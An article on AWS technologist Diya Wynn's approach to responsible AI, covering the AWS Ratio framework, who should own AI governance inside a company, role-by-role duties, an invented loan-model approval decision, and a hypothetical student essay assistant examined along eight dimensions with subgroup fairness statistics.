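# Diya Wynn on turning responsible AI principles into company practice

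## Who Diya Wynn is and what she argues

Diya Wynn is a technologist at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the part of Amazon that rents computing power and software, including AI services, over the internet. She started the AWS consulting team that advises customers on responsible AI, and she now works on the same subject in public policy. She mainly argues that a company that wants fair, safe and trustworthy AI has to organize its people, processes, culture and technology for that purpose, and that it has to start when it designs a system, because changes become harder later.

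Most of the public record of this work comes from Wynn's own talks and interviews, or from pages that AWS wrote or sponsored. These sources are good evidence of what she thinks but much weaker evidence of what her team achieved.

### The basic terms

Wynn uses "responsible AI" to mean a way of designing, building, deploying and using AI that lowers its risks and raises its benefits. In *Responsible AI is everybody’s job*, a December 2025 interview with MENA Tech, she called it "a holistic approach, not a purely technical feature". Because the definition includes use, it also covers a company that only buys its AI from a vendor. It leaves open what to do when a risk and a benefit conflict. Someone in the company has to decide, and much of Wynn's advice is about who should do so and when.

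In machine learning, a program finds patterns in data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The machine learning lifecycle consists of choosing the problem, design, data collection, training, testing, deployment and monitoring. In a customer brochure, AWS groups these stages into three phases: design and development, deployment, and ongoing use. A bank, for example, might choose to predict which borrowers will repay, gather records of past loans, train a model on them, test it, use it on new applications and then check whether its predictions stay accurate.

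An operating model is how a company arranges people, processes and technology to do a kind of work. At the bank, it covers who builds the lending model, which reviews the model goes through and what software the reviewers use. Governance is the rules, roles and checks that determine who may approve, change or stop the system, and who is accountable for it. In *Getting Started with Responsible Generative AI*, Wynn (2024) defines governance more briefly as "Processes to define, implement, and enforce responsible practices".

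### How the practice began

Wynn studied computer science at Spelman College and worked in early-stage companies and in consulting before she joined AWS in 2017. In May 2024 she told The AI Economy, a technology newsletter, that she had helped AWS customers move their systems to the cloud and prepare their organizations for the change. Her later advice reflects that background, as she compares responsible AI to any other "digital transformation", the consultants' term for rebuilding a business around new technology, and expects it to fail for similar reasons when leaders do not back it.

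Around 2019, Wynn was reading about big data, AI and virtual reality and noticed how few diverse voices were shaping them, according to *Responsible AI for the greater good* (2024), a company profile from AWS. She thought AWS could do something about this through its customers. By the profile's count, more than 100,000 customers use its AI and machine learning services, so advice to them could reach many more systems than AWS builds itself. Amazon lets employees at any level write up an idea and present it to leadership. Wynn told Essence, in an article that AWS sponsored, that she took hers to the leaders of Professional Services, the AWS consulting arm, in 2020. AWS approved and funded a customer-facing practice, a consulting team with a single speciality.

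Wynn gave a more commercial account of the same origin in Screaming in the Cloud's *AWS and the Journey to Responsible AI with Diya Wynn*, a podcast episode from AWS's re:Invent conference in late 2022. The host, Corey Quinn, asked what customers could have said to prompt AWS to create such a team. Wynn replied that interest and concern had been growing for about five years, and that AWS had surveyed its customer-facing staff to learn what customers were asking. Customers wanted to know what other companies were doing, what they should watch for and whether tools existed to reduce bias. Privacy and security often came up first. She gave no figures for the survey.

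The two accounts are broadly consistent. Wynn saw a social problem, and customers' questions gave her a business case for working on it. Customers assumed that AWS had seen another company solve the problem, but Wynn told Quinn that few companies had worked it out and that AWS did not have all the answers either. One of the team's first jobs was therefore to write down a repeatable way of working with customers.

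### AWS Ratio

The result was a framework called AWS Ratio, which Wynn presented in October 2021 at AI DIET World, a three-day event on data ethics. DataEthics4All's *Accelerating AI Adoption* preserves the talk. She began with a Deloitte study that found companies knew about the risks of bias and poor transparency but lacked the skills to deal with them. Ratio was meant to supply those skills. It was also meant to make the advice consistent across customers, a goal emphasized in her World Economic Forum biography.

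Wynn said her team takes a customer through stages. At each stage, they work through questions and main considerations, look for gaps and possible harms, and adopt best practices to close the gaps. The work runs "from discovery into production", that is, from a first look at what the company does with AI to a system in daily use. Wynn did not name the stages in between. She said the customer should come out with a new operating model that covers the whole machine learning lifecycle. It should apply to data labelers and decision-makers, as well as the data scientists who train models.

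Seven pillars guide this work. Wynn said they help a company address ethical concerns, show each person where and when their responsibility begins, and provide a way to monitor results and improve the process over time. She did not name the pillars in the talk, and AWS does not appear to have published a list of them. AWS refers to its "Responsible AI framework" on *Contact our Responsible ML Experts*, the page where customers could request an assessment from the team, but does not list the framework's parts there.

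The nearest candidate is a slide by Rebecca Gonzales, an AWS manager. Gonzales (2023), in *A Public Sector Perspective on Responsible AI*, showed a "Responsible AI framework" with seven elements:

- fit with the organization's mission, social norms and the law
- low bias and inclusive representation
- decisions and uses of data that people can understand
- protection of data, models and infrastructure
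- education about the system's purpose and effects
- human involvement and responsibility
- a diversity of skills, experiences and backgrounds among those involved

Wynn's view that the problem calls for law, philosophy and social science as well as engineering also appears in the slides, as does an operating model built on people, process and technology. But the slides mention neither Ratio nor Wynn. The seven elements may be the seven pillars, perhaps in a later version, but nothing public confirms this.

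### The argument

Wynn has made her case in pieces, over several years and to different audiences. Assembled, it runs like this:

1. Bias enters AI systems through data, through algorithms and through the people who build them.
2. Technical tools reach only part of that bias.
3. A company finds it harder to repair a system late than to design it well at the start.
4. Lost trust keeps people from using AI even where it would help them.
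5. A company should therefore change its people, processes, culture and technology together, and do so early.

In her 2021 talk, Wynn used a forecast from the research firm Gartner to explain the sources of bias. Gartner expected 85% of AI projects to give erroneous results because of bias in data, algorithms or teams, but this was not a count of projects that went wrong. Her own explanation to Quinn is more useful. She said that historical data reflect the unfairness of the institutions that produced them, and that builders bring assumptions from their schooling, background and experience. Her example in Essence is the car seat belt, which engineers in the 1950s designed to fit men's bodies, so women suffered serious injuries at higher rates. The harm arose because the engineers took one group as the standard, not because of a dataset or algorithm, and a modern product team can do the same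 before it collects any data.

Wynn recommends SageMaker Clarify, a tool AWS sells for checking data and models for bias. But in Tech Brew's *How AWS helps companies manage AI responsibly* (2023), she said the team must first decide, at the design stage, what would count as fair in the product. Without that decision, nobody knows which groups to compare or how large a difference to accept. Wynn also wants teams to ask whether AI suits the problem at all, which a bias test can't establish. She told Quinn that tools "complement" her team's framework. Her point about the limits of tools is the strongest part of her case because it doesn't depend on a survey or forecast.

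Wynn gives less support for her claim about late repairs. In her 2024 post for developers, she wrote that "it's much harder to retrofit and realign things later," but she gave no examples or cost figures. The Tech Brew interview does provide an explanation. A team's definition of fairness sets the product's requirements, the requirements guide the choice of data, and tests check whether the product meets them. A company that revises the definition after launch may have to redo all of that work. The difficulty depends on the repair, though, and some safeguards are easier to add late. In the same 2024 post, Wynn recommends filters that screen what users type and what the model returns, and a company can often place these around a finished model.

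Wynn said in 2021 that people do not trust what they do not understand, and that doubts about one company's product spread to the technology and then to the industry. This distrust hurts uses of AI she considers valuable, such as the work of Thorn, an organization that uses it to help find children caught up in sex trafficking. If distrust does spread this way, a careless company bears only part of the harm it causes, which weakens its motive to change. But Wynn also points to consequences for the company itself. She mentioned to Quinn the damage to a business that is caught undervaluing homes in communities of color. By 2025 she was also citing fines under the European Union's AI Act and the customers whom a badly designed product fails to serve.

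These premises give a company good reason to go beyond tools and some reason to start early, but they give weaker support for the claim that it must change everything at once. Nothing in the argument rules out training staff this year and rebuilding the review process the next. Wynn's practical advice is also less strict than her conclusion, since she told MENA Tech that a small startup should not try to copy everything a global enterprise does.

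In that interview she also explained the four parts. Culture is a shared sense of responsibility, so that staff think about possible harm as they build a product instead of running a checklist at the end. People need clear roles and the skills to fill them. A purchasing department, for example, needs to know what to ask a vendor before it buys a language model, an AI system that produces text. Processes build checks into the lifecycle, and technology means tools that support the company's choices "rather than fight them".

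Culture was the last of the four parts that Wynn listed separately. In 2021 she spoke of people, process and technology, a standard trio in business consulting, and by May 2024 she was also naming a "culture of responsibility". Culture is also the hardest part to observe from outside. She made it more concrete in an interview with Sweeney (2025), in *Fundamentals of a Responsible AI Framework*, by saying that responsible practices should match a company's structure and incentives. An outsider can at least ask whether a company rewards a manager who delays a launch over a failed fairness test.

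### From inclusion to public policy

In her early talks, Wynn put inclusion first. She told the 2021 audience that AI was as much a problem of inclusion, diversity and equity as of technology. In 2022 she described herself to Essence as a tech ethicist and gave photo recognition that works on darker skin and autocorrect that handles a wider range of gender terms as examples.

Then ChatGPT brought generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, to a mass public. Wynn said in September 2023 that it had made customers more aware of responsible AI and had raised questions about copyright and intellectual property. She told Tech Brew that her own message "hasn't changed" and that companies still needed a holistic approach with people at the center. But the list of risks grew. Her 2024 post covers false and plagiarized content, and it makes fairness one of eight dimensions for examining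 a system. The name Ratio no longer comes up in her interviews with The AI Economy, Sweeney or MENA Tech, and in June 2024, on the podcast The Road to Accountable AI's *Diya Wynn* (2024), she explained the company's general "Well-Architected" guidance for cloud customers.

She also began to use more business language. She told Sweeney that companies should treat responsible AI as "a business imperative, not a nice-to-have", and speaking to MENA Tech, she described the exclusion of some users partly as a missed opportunity. The audience may partly explain this change, since Essence is a magazine for Black women and Sweeney was writing for managers. She still addressed her older concern in Tech Talks Daily's *How AWS Is Building Trust Into Responsible AI Adoption* (2025), where she discussed how generative AI could help founders from underrepresented groups and why access to it is not enough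 without trust.

The larger change is her move from customer work to public policy. Wynn was already meeting legislators and policymakers in 2023, when she still led the customer practice, according to Ropes & Gray's *International IP Summit Biographies*. By December 2025 she had told MENA Tech, "My role is in public policy", and described work on how responsible AI meets laws and regulations. The move is hard to date because journalists kept using her older title of responsible AI lead. As of September 2026, Ragan Training listed her as Principal, Responsible AI, Public Policy at AWS.

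Her views on regulation have stayed fairly steady. In 2023 she expected the first AI laws to be imperfect and wanted lawmakers to include ways to revise them, but worried that rules might restrict access and innovation. Two years later she said that regulation would never keep pace with the technology, and she favored laws that target harms rather than particular models or techniques, because they would last longer. There is a sound case for that position, though it also suits the commercial interests of AWS, which sells the models and techniques in question.

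## Setting up responsibility inside a company

### What brings companies to the subject

Wynn sorts customers into three kinds by why they ask about responsible AI. Some have already suffered from a failure of their own. Others have not, but want to do right by the people their products affect. The third kind are waiting for regulation to set out what they have to do.

Knowing why a company is interested in responsible AI gives an adviser some idea of how long that interest will last. After a public failure, executives may fund the work quickly and then lose interest once press coverage stops. A company that waits for a law has little reason to do more than the law requires.

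Companies that start responsible AI work without outside pressure may be the smallest group. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 people who worked on responsible AI at 19 organizations, most of them in the United States. The interviewees usually described their employers as reactive. Disastrous press coverage and legal compliance were among the most common reasons to act. Some staff used the fear of bad press to win investment, by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organization, found out about a problem. The interviews took place in late 2019, just before Wynn's practice began and well before generative AI made the subject familiar to executives.

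### The three foundations

Wynn told MENA Tech that companies of any size should start by defining their principles, securing the support of their leaders and investing in education.

Wynn uses "principles" to mean the properties a company wants its AI systems to have. AWS calls these properties dimensions. Her examples were fairness, robustness, security, privacy and veracity, which is how truthful and reliable a system's answers are. The company should state which dimensions matter to it and how it will test and measure them.

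Measuring fairness causes more trouble than choosing principles. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. One of them had recommended tools that compare a system's performance across demographic groups. The engineers asked what score they had to reach, 80% or 85%, and often neither the law nor the company had set one. If a company leaves that number open until the test results come in, the team that wants to launch has an incentive to pick one its product already meets. Wynn's advice to settle the definition of fairness at the design stage guards against this. She does not say who should pick the number, though, and a lawyer and a product manager could easily disagree about it.

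Wynn's second foundation is leadership. She wants leaders who will prioritize the work, fund it and hold teams accountable, "not just sponsor experiments". This is the part of her advice that independent research supports best. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 product managers, who plan a product and coordinate the team that builds it, and surveyed 303 more. Where leaders were committed and the organization had stated principles, some responsible practices were up to 14 times more likely. That is the largest effect they report, but it is a correlation. Companies whose leaders care about the subject may also have more money or more experienced staff.

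Ali and colleagues' interviews suggest why leadership matters. A former engineer told them that sometimes no vice president would defend the ethics team when it got in the way of a product launch. Product managers can ignore the advice of a team in that position without consequence.

The third foundation is education for every team that works with AI. Everyone should learn what the company means by responsible AI, and engineers and data scientists also need specific practices and tools that make those practices feasible day to day. Uthman Ali, who runs responsible AI at the energy company BP, said on The Road to Accountable AI that he also favors training that varies by role, from casual users of AI to data scientists.

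Wynn's clearest example of this work is an insurance company that she described to Tech Brew in 2023. The company told AWS that it knew its data was biased, and that it wanted its staff to understand the problem and build AI that reduced it. Wynn's team built a training program from AWS's internal material and other sources. The insurer had already accepted the problem, which Wynn called fortunate, so the case shows how her team helps a willing customer. She did not say whether the insurer's models became fairer.

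Inside AWS, Wynn created the Responsible AI Champions program, which brings together groups of people from different disciplines and roles to learn the main issues and AWS's own strategy. According to AWS, graduates become ambassadors who share what they have learned with their teams and customers, and they can help customers make choices about governance. The company's profile of Wynn does not include the number of graduates, or whether champions get working time for the role or any say over a launch.

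Ambassadors may struggle with colleagues who think the subject has nothing to do with them. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), researchers worked with a technology organization that wanted all its teams to adopt responsible AI processes. They had planned to improve its templates, checklists and audits. But after sitting in on three governance meetings and eight project meetings in 2023, they concluded that the more pressing problem was that practitioners felt disconnected from these tools and resisted using them. The researchers urge caution in applying this result beyond the one organization they studied, but it suggests that a company should find out why employees are skeptical before it orders more training.

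### Choosing an owner

A company also needs someone to run AI governance. Wynn told MENA Tech that no single arrangement suits every company, and she named three options.

Wynn considers a risk or security assurance department the natural owner of responsible AI where it already handles compliance and audits. Product teams know the department's review routines, and it can add AI to them without building a new organization. But, like an auditor, it may not look at a system until the system is nearly finished.

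The legal department knows which laws apply, and a product manager will hesitate to overrule it. But lawyers may consider only whether a product is lawful. Workday, which sells software for managing employees, has tried to avoid this. Its responsible AI team is part of the legal department but also includes specialists in policy, data science and products. The company also uses model review boards and risk assessments that involve several departments.

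A center of excellence is a new specialist unit that works alongside product teams. It can recruit the mix of skills that Wynn thinks the subject needs and join a project while the design is still open. But it starts with no authority of its own, and it can easily end up without power or resources. Ravit Dotan, an AI ethics researcher who advises companies, argued in *Ravit Dotan* (The Road to Accountable AI, 2025) that companies have moved AI ethics into separate teams that lack both.

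AWS divides responsible AI work among several teams. Some evaluate and test systems together with the groups that build them. Governance staff check whether the company complies with new rules, and Wynn's own team works on public policy. This lets each group use its own expertise, but Wynn did not say which teams, if any, can stop a launch, and a company would need to know that before copying the arrangement.

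Wynn advises a company to look at how heavily it uses AI, how mature the organization is and how many applications it runs before deciding how much structure it needs. For a startup, the full structure of a global enterprise would be overwhelming and unnecessary.

Dotan's research supports her on this and adds a warning. In Pondering AI's *Reframing Responsible AI with Ravit Dotan*, Dotan described a study with 32 participants from large and small companies. Several small companies did good work without written policies, and Dotan thinks a team of ten does not need an elaborate process. But these good habits depend on the people who happen to work there, and a company may lose the habits as it grows. Dotan also found small companies that published ethics documents their staff did not follow. In the most extreme case, the company wrote the document purely for show. A startup can do without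 a committee, but it should write down the few things it does and who does them.

### Who does what

Wynn assigns duties by role. She listed most of them for The AI Economy in 2024 and added procurement in her interview with MENA Tech. The last column applies the duties to an invented bank that is building a model to recommend decisions on small loans.

| Role | Duty | At the invented bank |
|---|---|---|
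| Product manager | Decide what is fair and make it a design requirement | Sets a limit on how much more often the model may reject reliable borrowers in one group than in others |
| Data curator | Gather data that reflect all the communities concerned | Checks that the loan records include enough self-employed borrowers |
| Tester | Measure the system against the original requirements | Compares the model's errors for self-employed and salaried borrowers |
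| Developer | Follow concrete practices, with tools that support them | Runs the agreed checks while building the model |
| Procurement officer | Question vendors before buying an AI system | Asks the supplier of a credit score how it tested the score |

Wynn adds that the people who use a system share the responsibility, since a fair model can still do harm in the wrong setting. On The Road to Accountable AI, Richa Kaul of Complyance suggested that procurement officers ask where customers' data goes, whether the vendor uses that data to train models for other clients, and what the vendor does to reduce false answers. Kaul thinks many corporate AI committees lack the technical knowledge to ask such questions.

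The order of the work is as important as the list, because data curators and testers both rely on the product manager's definition of fairness. Ali and colleagues' interviewees reported good experiences when a product team consulted them at the idea stage. More often, the team arrived with a trained model and a launch date, and everyone scrambled to correct the model before launch. A responsible AI lead quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Three Obstacles Slowing Responsible AI* had the same complaint: "We’re consulted only after the product is built, not while it’s being designed." Wynn's own talks lack independent support for her claim that late changes are difficult. These accounts provide some, but they include no cost figures.

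The product manager's duty therefore matters most. Ali and colleagues found that product managers also controlled the time and money for ethics work, so ethics staff had to negotiate with them for both. Yet the managers whom Smith and colleagues studied saw themselves as guardrails who uphold the standards senior leaders have set, not as gatekeepers who could decide an ethical question. They could review their team's work or protect private data on their own initiative, but they needed the organization's backing to commission an audit or delay a product.

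### Everyone's job, or nobody's

Wynn often begins by telling people that responsible AI is everyone's responsibility. But if everyone is responsible, each person can assume that somebody else has dealt with the problem, and nobody has to answer for it when things go wrong. This can happen with the guardrail managers, whose colleagues look to them for a decision while the managers look to their own superiors. Smith and colleagues found that this diffuse sense of responsibility held product managers back from acting.

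Interviews with responsible AI staff support the objection. One person told Rakova and colleagues that raising a new concern about harm or unfairness prompted the question "Whose job is this?" Eleven of their 26 interviewees did the work as volunteers, outside their official jobs, and 14 worked alone. Volunteers had trouble fitting the work into their performance reviews, and some risked their careers to investigate models that were close to release. In several cases, employers created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias. Rakova and colleagues found their interviewees through personal recommendations, so we cannot tell from the figures how common volunteering was across the industry.

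Most of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed had held official ethics jobs, but they still described three obstacles. Companies put product launches before everything else. They rewarded staff for results they could measure, such as revenue or monthly users, and the benefit of an ethics review was hard to measure. Frequent reorganizations also broke up the working relationships that ethics staff relied on in place of authority, and one intern had three bosses in three months. People who spoke up took a personal risk. One man left the company where he had started the AI ethics work because he expected to be the one who had to blow the whistle, with no protection.

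Ali and colleagues mention Amazon's corporate value "bias for action" as one of the slogans that set an expectation of speed, but they kept their interviewees' employers anonymous, so their findings can't be tied to AWS specifically. They contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many of the others declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice.

Conditions have improved since then, but not enough to answer the objection. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners published up to August 2025. It found that awareness had grown and the work had become more professional and routine, but staff still often lacked the training and organizational support to do it well. Another literature review, Ruster's *Responsible AI Practices*, lists "power to act" and organizational culture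 among four common barriers. The research describes these problems better than it tests solutions. Of the 161 studies in the first review, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so nobody can say with much confidence which way of organizing the work produces safer or fairer products.

Even a team with a budget can lose it. In *Responsible AI is dying. Long live responsible AI*, Causey (2025), who had led responsible AI at the job site Indeed, wrote that very few teams with "AI" in their name had suffered cuts as deep as responsible AI teams had. This was his impression rather than a count. He chose to focus on causes within the field, and in his view its teams often lacked technical skill, claimed authority over too many questions and offered things that product teams did not want. Their successes were also invisible, because prevented harms never appear in anyone's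 results. In a podcast interview, *Trey Causey*, he argued that such teams need enough technical competence to build solutions themselves.

Part of this criticism applies to Wynn's approach. A team that sets out to change a company's culture, people, processes and technology has such a broad mandate that it will have trouble showing an executive what it achieved with the money it spent. This is easier for a team with a narrower job, such as testing every lending model before launch, because it can report how many models it tested.

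Wynn's advice suggests a reply to the objection, though she has not answered it directly. When she told The AI Economy that no individual could own all of responsible AI, she was talking about the work of designing, developing, implementing and using it. In the MENA Tech interview, she said governance should have an owner and leaders should hold teams accountable. On this reading, everyone has a duty, one department checks whether people carry it out, and executives act when they don't.

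That would have helped the volunteers whom Rakova and colleagues met, because they would have known whose job it was. It would have helped Ali and colleagues' interviewees less, because they already had the job. They wanted their leaders to provide resources, compulsory reviews early in development and the authority to require changes before a launch. Wynn asks for funding and for checks throughout the lifecycle, but she is vague about authority. She told MENA Tech that responsible AI "gives you permission to say no" but did not say who has that permission.

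Rakova and colleagues also ran a workshop in which 13 small groups discussed how an AI company could do better. Several groups wanted many people, from individual employees to oversight committees and board members, to be able to veto a system, and wanted the veto to be final. Dotan's findings are a reason to use such a power sparingly. In the large companies she studied, product teams saw ethics staff as "stoppers", and some teams avoided a compulsory review by presenting a new feature as a change to an old one. She would start with the few units that care most about responsible AI, build a process that helps them and extend it from there. That seems a sensible way to introduce a veto too. A product team is less likely to evade a veto based on a limit it agreed to at the design stage.

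### One approval decision

Helena Yin Koeppl, who advises executives for AWS, recommends in AWS's *Responsible AI* that companies make executives clearly accountable, set up review boards with members from several departments, and keep a registry of each model's purpose and limitations. The following invented example combines these recommendations with Wynn's advice.

The bank's loan model is ready, and the product manager asks to launch it. At the design stage, the bank agreed to test the model on past borrowers who repaid in full. To pass, the model's rejection rate for any group of these borrowers can be at most three percentage points above its overall rate. The testers find that the model would have rejected 8% of these borrowers overall but 15% of the self-employed ones.

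The head of consumer lending decides whether to launch and answers for the model afterwards. The head of model risk, who works in a separate department and chairs the review board, can block any use that misses an agreed limit, and blocks the model for self-employed applicants. The head of consumer lending then approves it for salaried applicants only. Loan officers will continue to decide on self-employed applicants while the data team looks for more records. The bank enters the decision in its registry:

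| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Recommends decisions on small loans to salaried applicants |
| Limitation | Staff may not use it for self-employed applicants |
| Requirement | A gap of at most three percentage points, agreed at the design stage |
| Test result | A gap of seven points for self-employed borrowers |
| Block | Head of model risk, with date and reason |
| Approval | Head of consumer lending, with date and conditions |
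| Next review | In three months, or as soon as the data team has the new records |

Only the chief executive can lift the block, and has to sign a written reason that goes into the same registry.

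## Building responsibility into an AI product

In a June 2024 post, Wynn took developers through an imaginary product, a generative AI assistant that helps students improve their essays. She comes from a family of teachers and wanted an example from education. The post gives only one question and one safeguard for each of eight properties, but they are specific enough to test.

### Deciding whom to design for

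The team building the assistant has to decide whom it will serve before it can define good help. In the World Economic Forum's *Towards responsible AI*, published in October 2023, Wynn argued for involving those people. She defines inclusion as deliberately considering everyone who may use an AI product or be affected by it. Ideally a diverse team would do this from the start, but a company can't count on having one. Wynn cited figures showing that women held 26% of data and AI jobs, and that 4.2% of data scientists were Black and 6.9% were Hispanic or Latino. She wants more AI education for underrepresented groups, but that will take years to change those numbers, so she also suggests ways to hear from people who aren't represented on the team.

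A company can consult employee resource groups, which bring together staff who share a background or an experience, such as a disability. Wynn says members are often willing to help because a better product benefits their own community. A group for dyslexic employees, for example, might notice within an hour that the assistant's comments are too long to read. But the assistant is for school students, and employees may hesitate to criticize their employer's product, so the company still needs to try it with students and teachers. It should also give employees working time for the reviews, which can otherwise become extra unpaid work.

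Personas, which are short descriptions of typical users, help a team keep absent people in mind. Wynn told Screaming in the Cloud that designers should think about "the outliers". For the assistant, these might include a 15-year-old who writes in her second language and a boy with dyslexia who dictates his essays. But the team invents its personas, so they can contain the same assumptions as the rest of the design. Talking to a student who dictates essays would help check those assumptions.

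Wynn's article also lists questions a company should answer in its plan for a generative AI system. Who are the main users, and who will the system affect most? Do the data represent those people? What are the risks? How will the company collect feedback, what will it tell the public, and how can it roll the system back?

Some of the people a writing assistant affects most may never use it. Teachers will grade essays it helped improve, and students without it will compete against classmates who have it. The company's choice of training data matters too, because a collection of prize-winning essays, for example, would mostly represent schools that enter competitions.

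The company would roll the assistant back by returning to an earlier version or switching off a feature. It has to keep the earlier version working and name someone who can order the change on a Sunday night, when students are finishing their essays. Even a quick rollback can't correct a grade a teacher has already given.

### The eight dimensions

Wynn examines the assistant along the eight dimensions that AWS uses for all AI systems. Her questions, in shortened form, are:

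| Dimension | Wynn's question |
|---|---|
| Fairness | Does the assistant reflect different writing styles, topics and cultures? |
| Explainability | How can it give students clear reasons for its suggestions? |
| Robustness and veracity | Can someone trick it into producing false or plagiarized text? |
| Privacy and security | Can it help without using personal information? |
| Governance | How can the code enforce the company's guidelines? |
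| Safety | How can the company keep harmful content away from students? |
| Controllability | How can users have suitable control over it? |
| Transparency | How can the company explain its abilities, limits and possible biases? |

To test for fairness, Wynn would write prompts that cover a wide range of styles, topics and cultures, run them through the assistant and compare the tone, quality and type of suggestions. If essays about one religion get colder comments than essays about another, the team has found a problem. But the comparison will miss a bias that affects every answer. For example, if the assistant tells all students to put their main claim in the first paragraph, its advice is consistent but counts against students who learned to build up to a conclusion.

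Wynn's safeguard for explainability is attention visualization. A language model splits a text into small pieces, and numbers called attention weights set how much each piece draws on the others. Wynn would explain a suggestion to the student by highlighting the pieces with the largest weights. These weights show where the model drew information from, but they may not show why it made the suggestion. If the assistant suggests cutting a paragraph and highlights the word "however", for example, the student still doesn't know what is wrong with the paragraph. A model also has many layers that each mix the pieces together, so a word highlighted in a late layer may carry information from the whole sentence.

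Wynn relies on filters for both veracity and safety. For veracity, she would screen the student's request and then check the answer for untrue claims and copied passages. A fact-checking program can only compare a claim with the sources it has, so an invented quotation from a little-known memoir may get through. For safety, she would block banned words, toxic language and sensitive topics, and send repeated violations to a person for review. This filter could repeatedly flag a student writing a history essay about lynching, and it might miss cruel advice in polite language.

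Wynn would protect privacy by telling students to leave out personal details, designing the assistant to reject them, and encrypting what it stores. Software can recognize a phone number fairly easily. It will have more trouble recognizing that a college application essay about a parent's illness could identify the writer to anyone at the school, even if it names nobody. Blocking every such essay would protect privacy, but students would lose help with one of the hardest things they have to write.

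Keeping personal data out also makes fairness harder to measure. The company has to know which students are dyslexic to find out whether the assistant helps them as well as it helps others. It could run a separate test with volunteers who agree to share that information. Wynn doesn't discuss this conflict, but a team that follows her advice on both privacy and fairness will face it.

Wynn would automate part of governance by having a program check that the content filters and bias tests are still there whenever a developer changes the code. This is a good defense against forgetfulness. But confirming that a filter is present doesn't show that it works, and a developer in a hurry may be able to switch the check off.

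For controllability, Wynn would let students adjust the level of help and let administrators send content to a person for review. Without an upper limit, a student could raise the level until the assistant writes the essay. A teacher would want to set that limit, so the company should decide early whether teachers count as administrators.

Transparency requires clearly disclosing what the assistant can do and where it may go wrong. Wynn would base these disclosures on the design, the test results and the documentation for the underlying model. Even an accurate disclosure doesn't help a 14-year-old who clicks past it, so a short warning beside each suggested quotation would probably do more good than a page of terms.

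### Testing each group separately

Nobody built the assistant, so Wynn's post gives no test results. But Wynn told Tech Brew about a real customer, a cosmetics company, that faced a similar design problem during the pandemic. Shoppers had stopped visiting stores, where staff would normally help them choose cosmetics, so the company considered making recommendations with computer vision, software that interprets images. Her team advised the company on handling feedback and on building a system that worked for all the customers it wanted to serve. She did not name the company or say how well the system worked.

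Wynn's standard in the World Economic Forum article covered the people a product may affect, a broader group than the customers a company wants to serve. A company that sells only pale shades of foundation could meet a standard based on its intended customers and still exclude most of the world.

Wynn's measure of fairness in the interview was equal performance across subgroups, though the details depend on the application. To see why the company has to look at each group, suppose it tests the system on 1,000 customers and counts a recommendation as correct when a trained consultant agrees with the shade.

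| Customers | Tested | Served correctly | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter-skinned | 900 | 855 | 95% |
| Darker-skinned | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| All | 1,000 | 925 | 92.5% |

The overall rate looks good because nine out of ten customers in the test have lighter skin. But the system fails darker-skinned customers six times as often as lighter-skinned ones, a gap of 25 percentage points.

Separate figures for each group are not enough if one group is very small. Wynn told Tech Brew that AWS wants "no statistical difference" in its services' output across groups, but a service can meet that standard because too few people were tested. Suppose the company had tested only 20 darker-skinned customers and served 17 of them correctly (85%), against the same 855 of 900 (95%). Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.08, which means that if the system worked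 equally well for both groups, chance alone would produce a result at least this uneven about 8% of the time. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant only when the p-value is below 0.05, so the company could report no statistically significant difference despite a gap of ten points.

This result means only that the company tested too few people. With 17 successes out of 20, the true rate for darker-skinned customers could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 97%. A common approximate test would make the same gap significant, with a p-value of about 0.047, but it is unreliable with so few failures. If the company had found the same 85% among 200 darker-skinned customers, both tests would have shown a clear difference. A company that only has to avoid a significant result has a reason to test as few people as possible from small groups.

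Very large samples create the opposite problem. With 100,000 people in each group, the difference between 95% and 94.5% would be statistically significant, though few customers would notice it.

A fixed limit, like the invented bank's three points, avoids both problems if the company has to show that the real gap is below the limit. Suppose the limit is five points and the system truly serves both groups correctly 95% of the time. With 900 lighter-skinned customers in the test, the company would need roughly 180 darker-skinned customers for an 80% chance of showing that the system meets the limit.

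### What the AWS tools can do

In the Tech Brew interview, Wynn promoted two AWS resources, SageMaker Clarify and AI Service Cards. Clarify belongs in the testing and monitoring stages. According to AWS, it examines specific attributes to detect bias in data before training, in the trained model and in the deployed model. The cosmetics company could use it to compare results by skin tone if someone had recorded each customer's skin tone. The company would still have to decide how large a gap in results to accept. For the writing assistant, teachers would first have to judge which suggestions were good, because an essay has no single correct answer.

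Amazon Bedrock Guardrails could supply several of the filters in Wynn's design. It screens text and images for harmful content, removes sensitive information and tries to detect false statements by a model. It also works with models that a company runs outside AWS. AWS advertises that it blocks "up to 88%" of harmful content, which means at least 120 of every 1,000 harmful items would get through. The figure doesn't include false alarms, such as the history essay about lynching, and the company would have to measure those with real student work.

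AWS published its first three AI Service Cards, which describe its own services, in 2022. Company representatives told Reuters that customers could use the cards to see the limitations of specific services, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon rolling out AI Service Cards for transparency on facial recognition limitations*. On the day of the launch, Wynn explained on Screaming in the Cloud how the cards build on model cards, which each describe a single model. Because one AWS service may combine several models, a Service Card covers the whole service, including its intended use, its performance and how to get the best results from it.

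A company could use facts from these cards in its own disclosures, as Wynn suggests, but a card can't replace the company's own tests. In its card for the AI model *Amazon Nova 2 Lite*, AWS says customers should assess any AI service on their own content for each use. AWS can't know in advance what instructions a school software company will give the model, or how its students write. AWS also has a commercial interest in how a card presents the service.

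### The Responsible AI Lens

In November 2025, AWS added a much fuller guide, the *Responsible AI Lens* (2025), to its Well-Architected advice for cloud customers. The Lens has ten dimensions where Wynn's post has eight, because it separates privacy from security and veracity from robustness. In the launch post, Rachna Chadha and Peter Hallinan credit AWS's responsible AI scientists and solution architects with the work and do not mention Wynn. Her advice has a lot in common with the Lens, but that isn't evidence that she wrote any of it.

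The Lens has eight focus areas, each with questions and best practices. Applied to the writing assistant, they might work like this:

1. Describe the use case. The team chooses feedback on the structure of history essays, a narrower task than "help with writing", and checks that the task needs AI at all.
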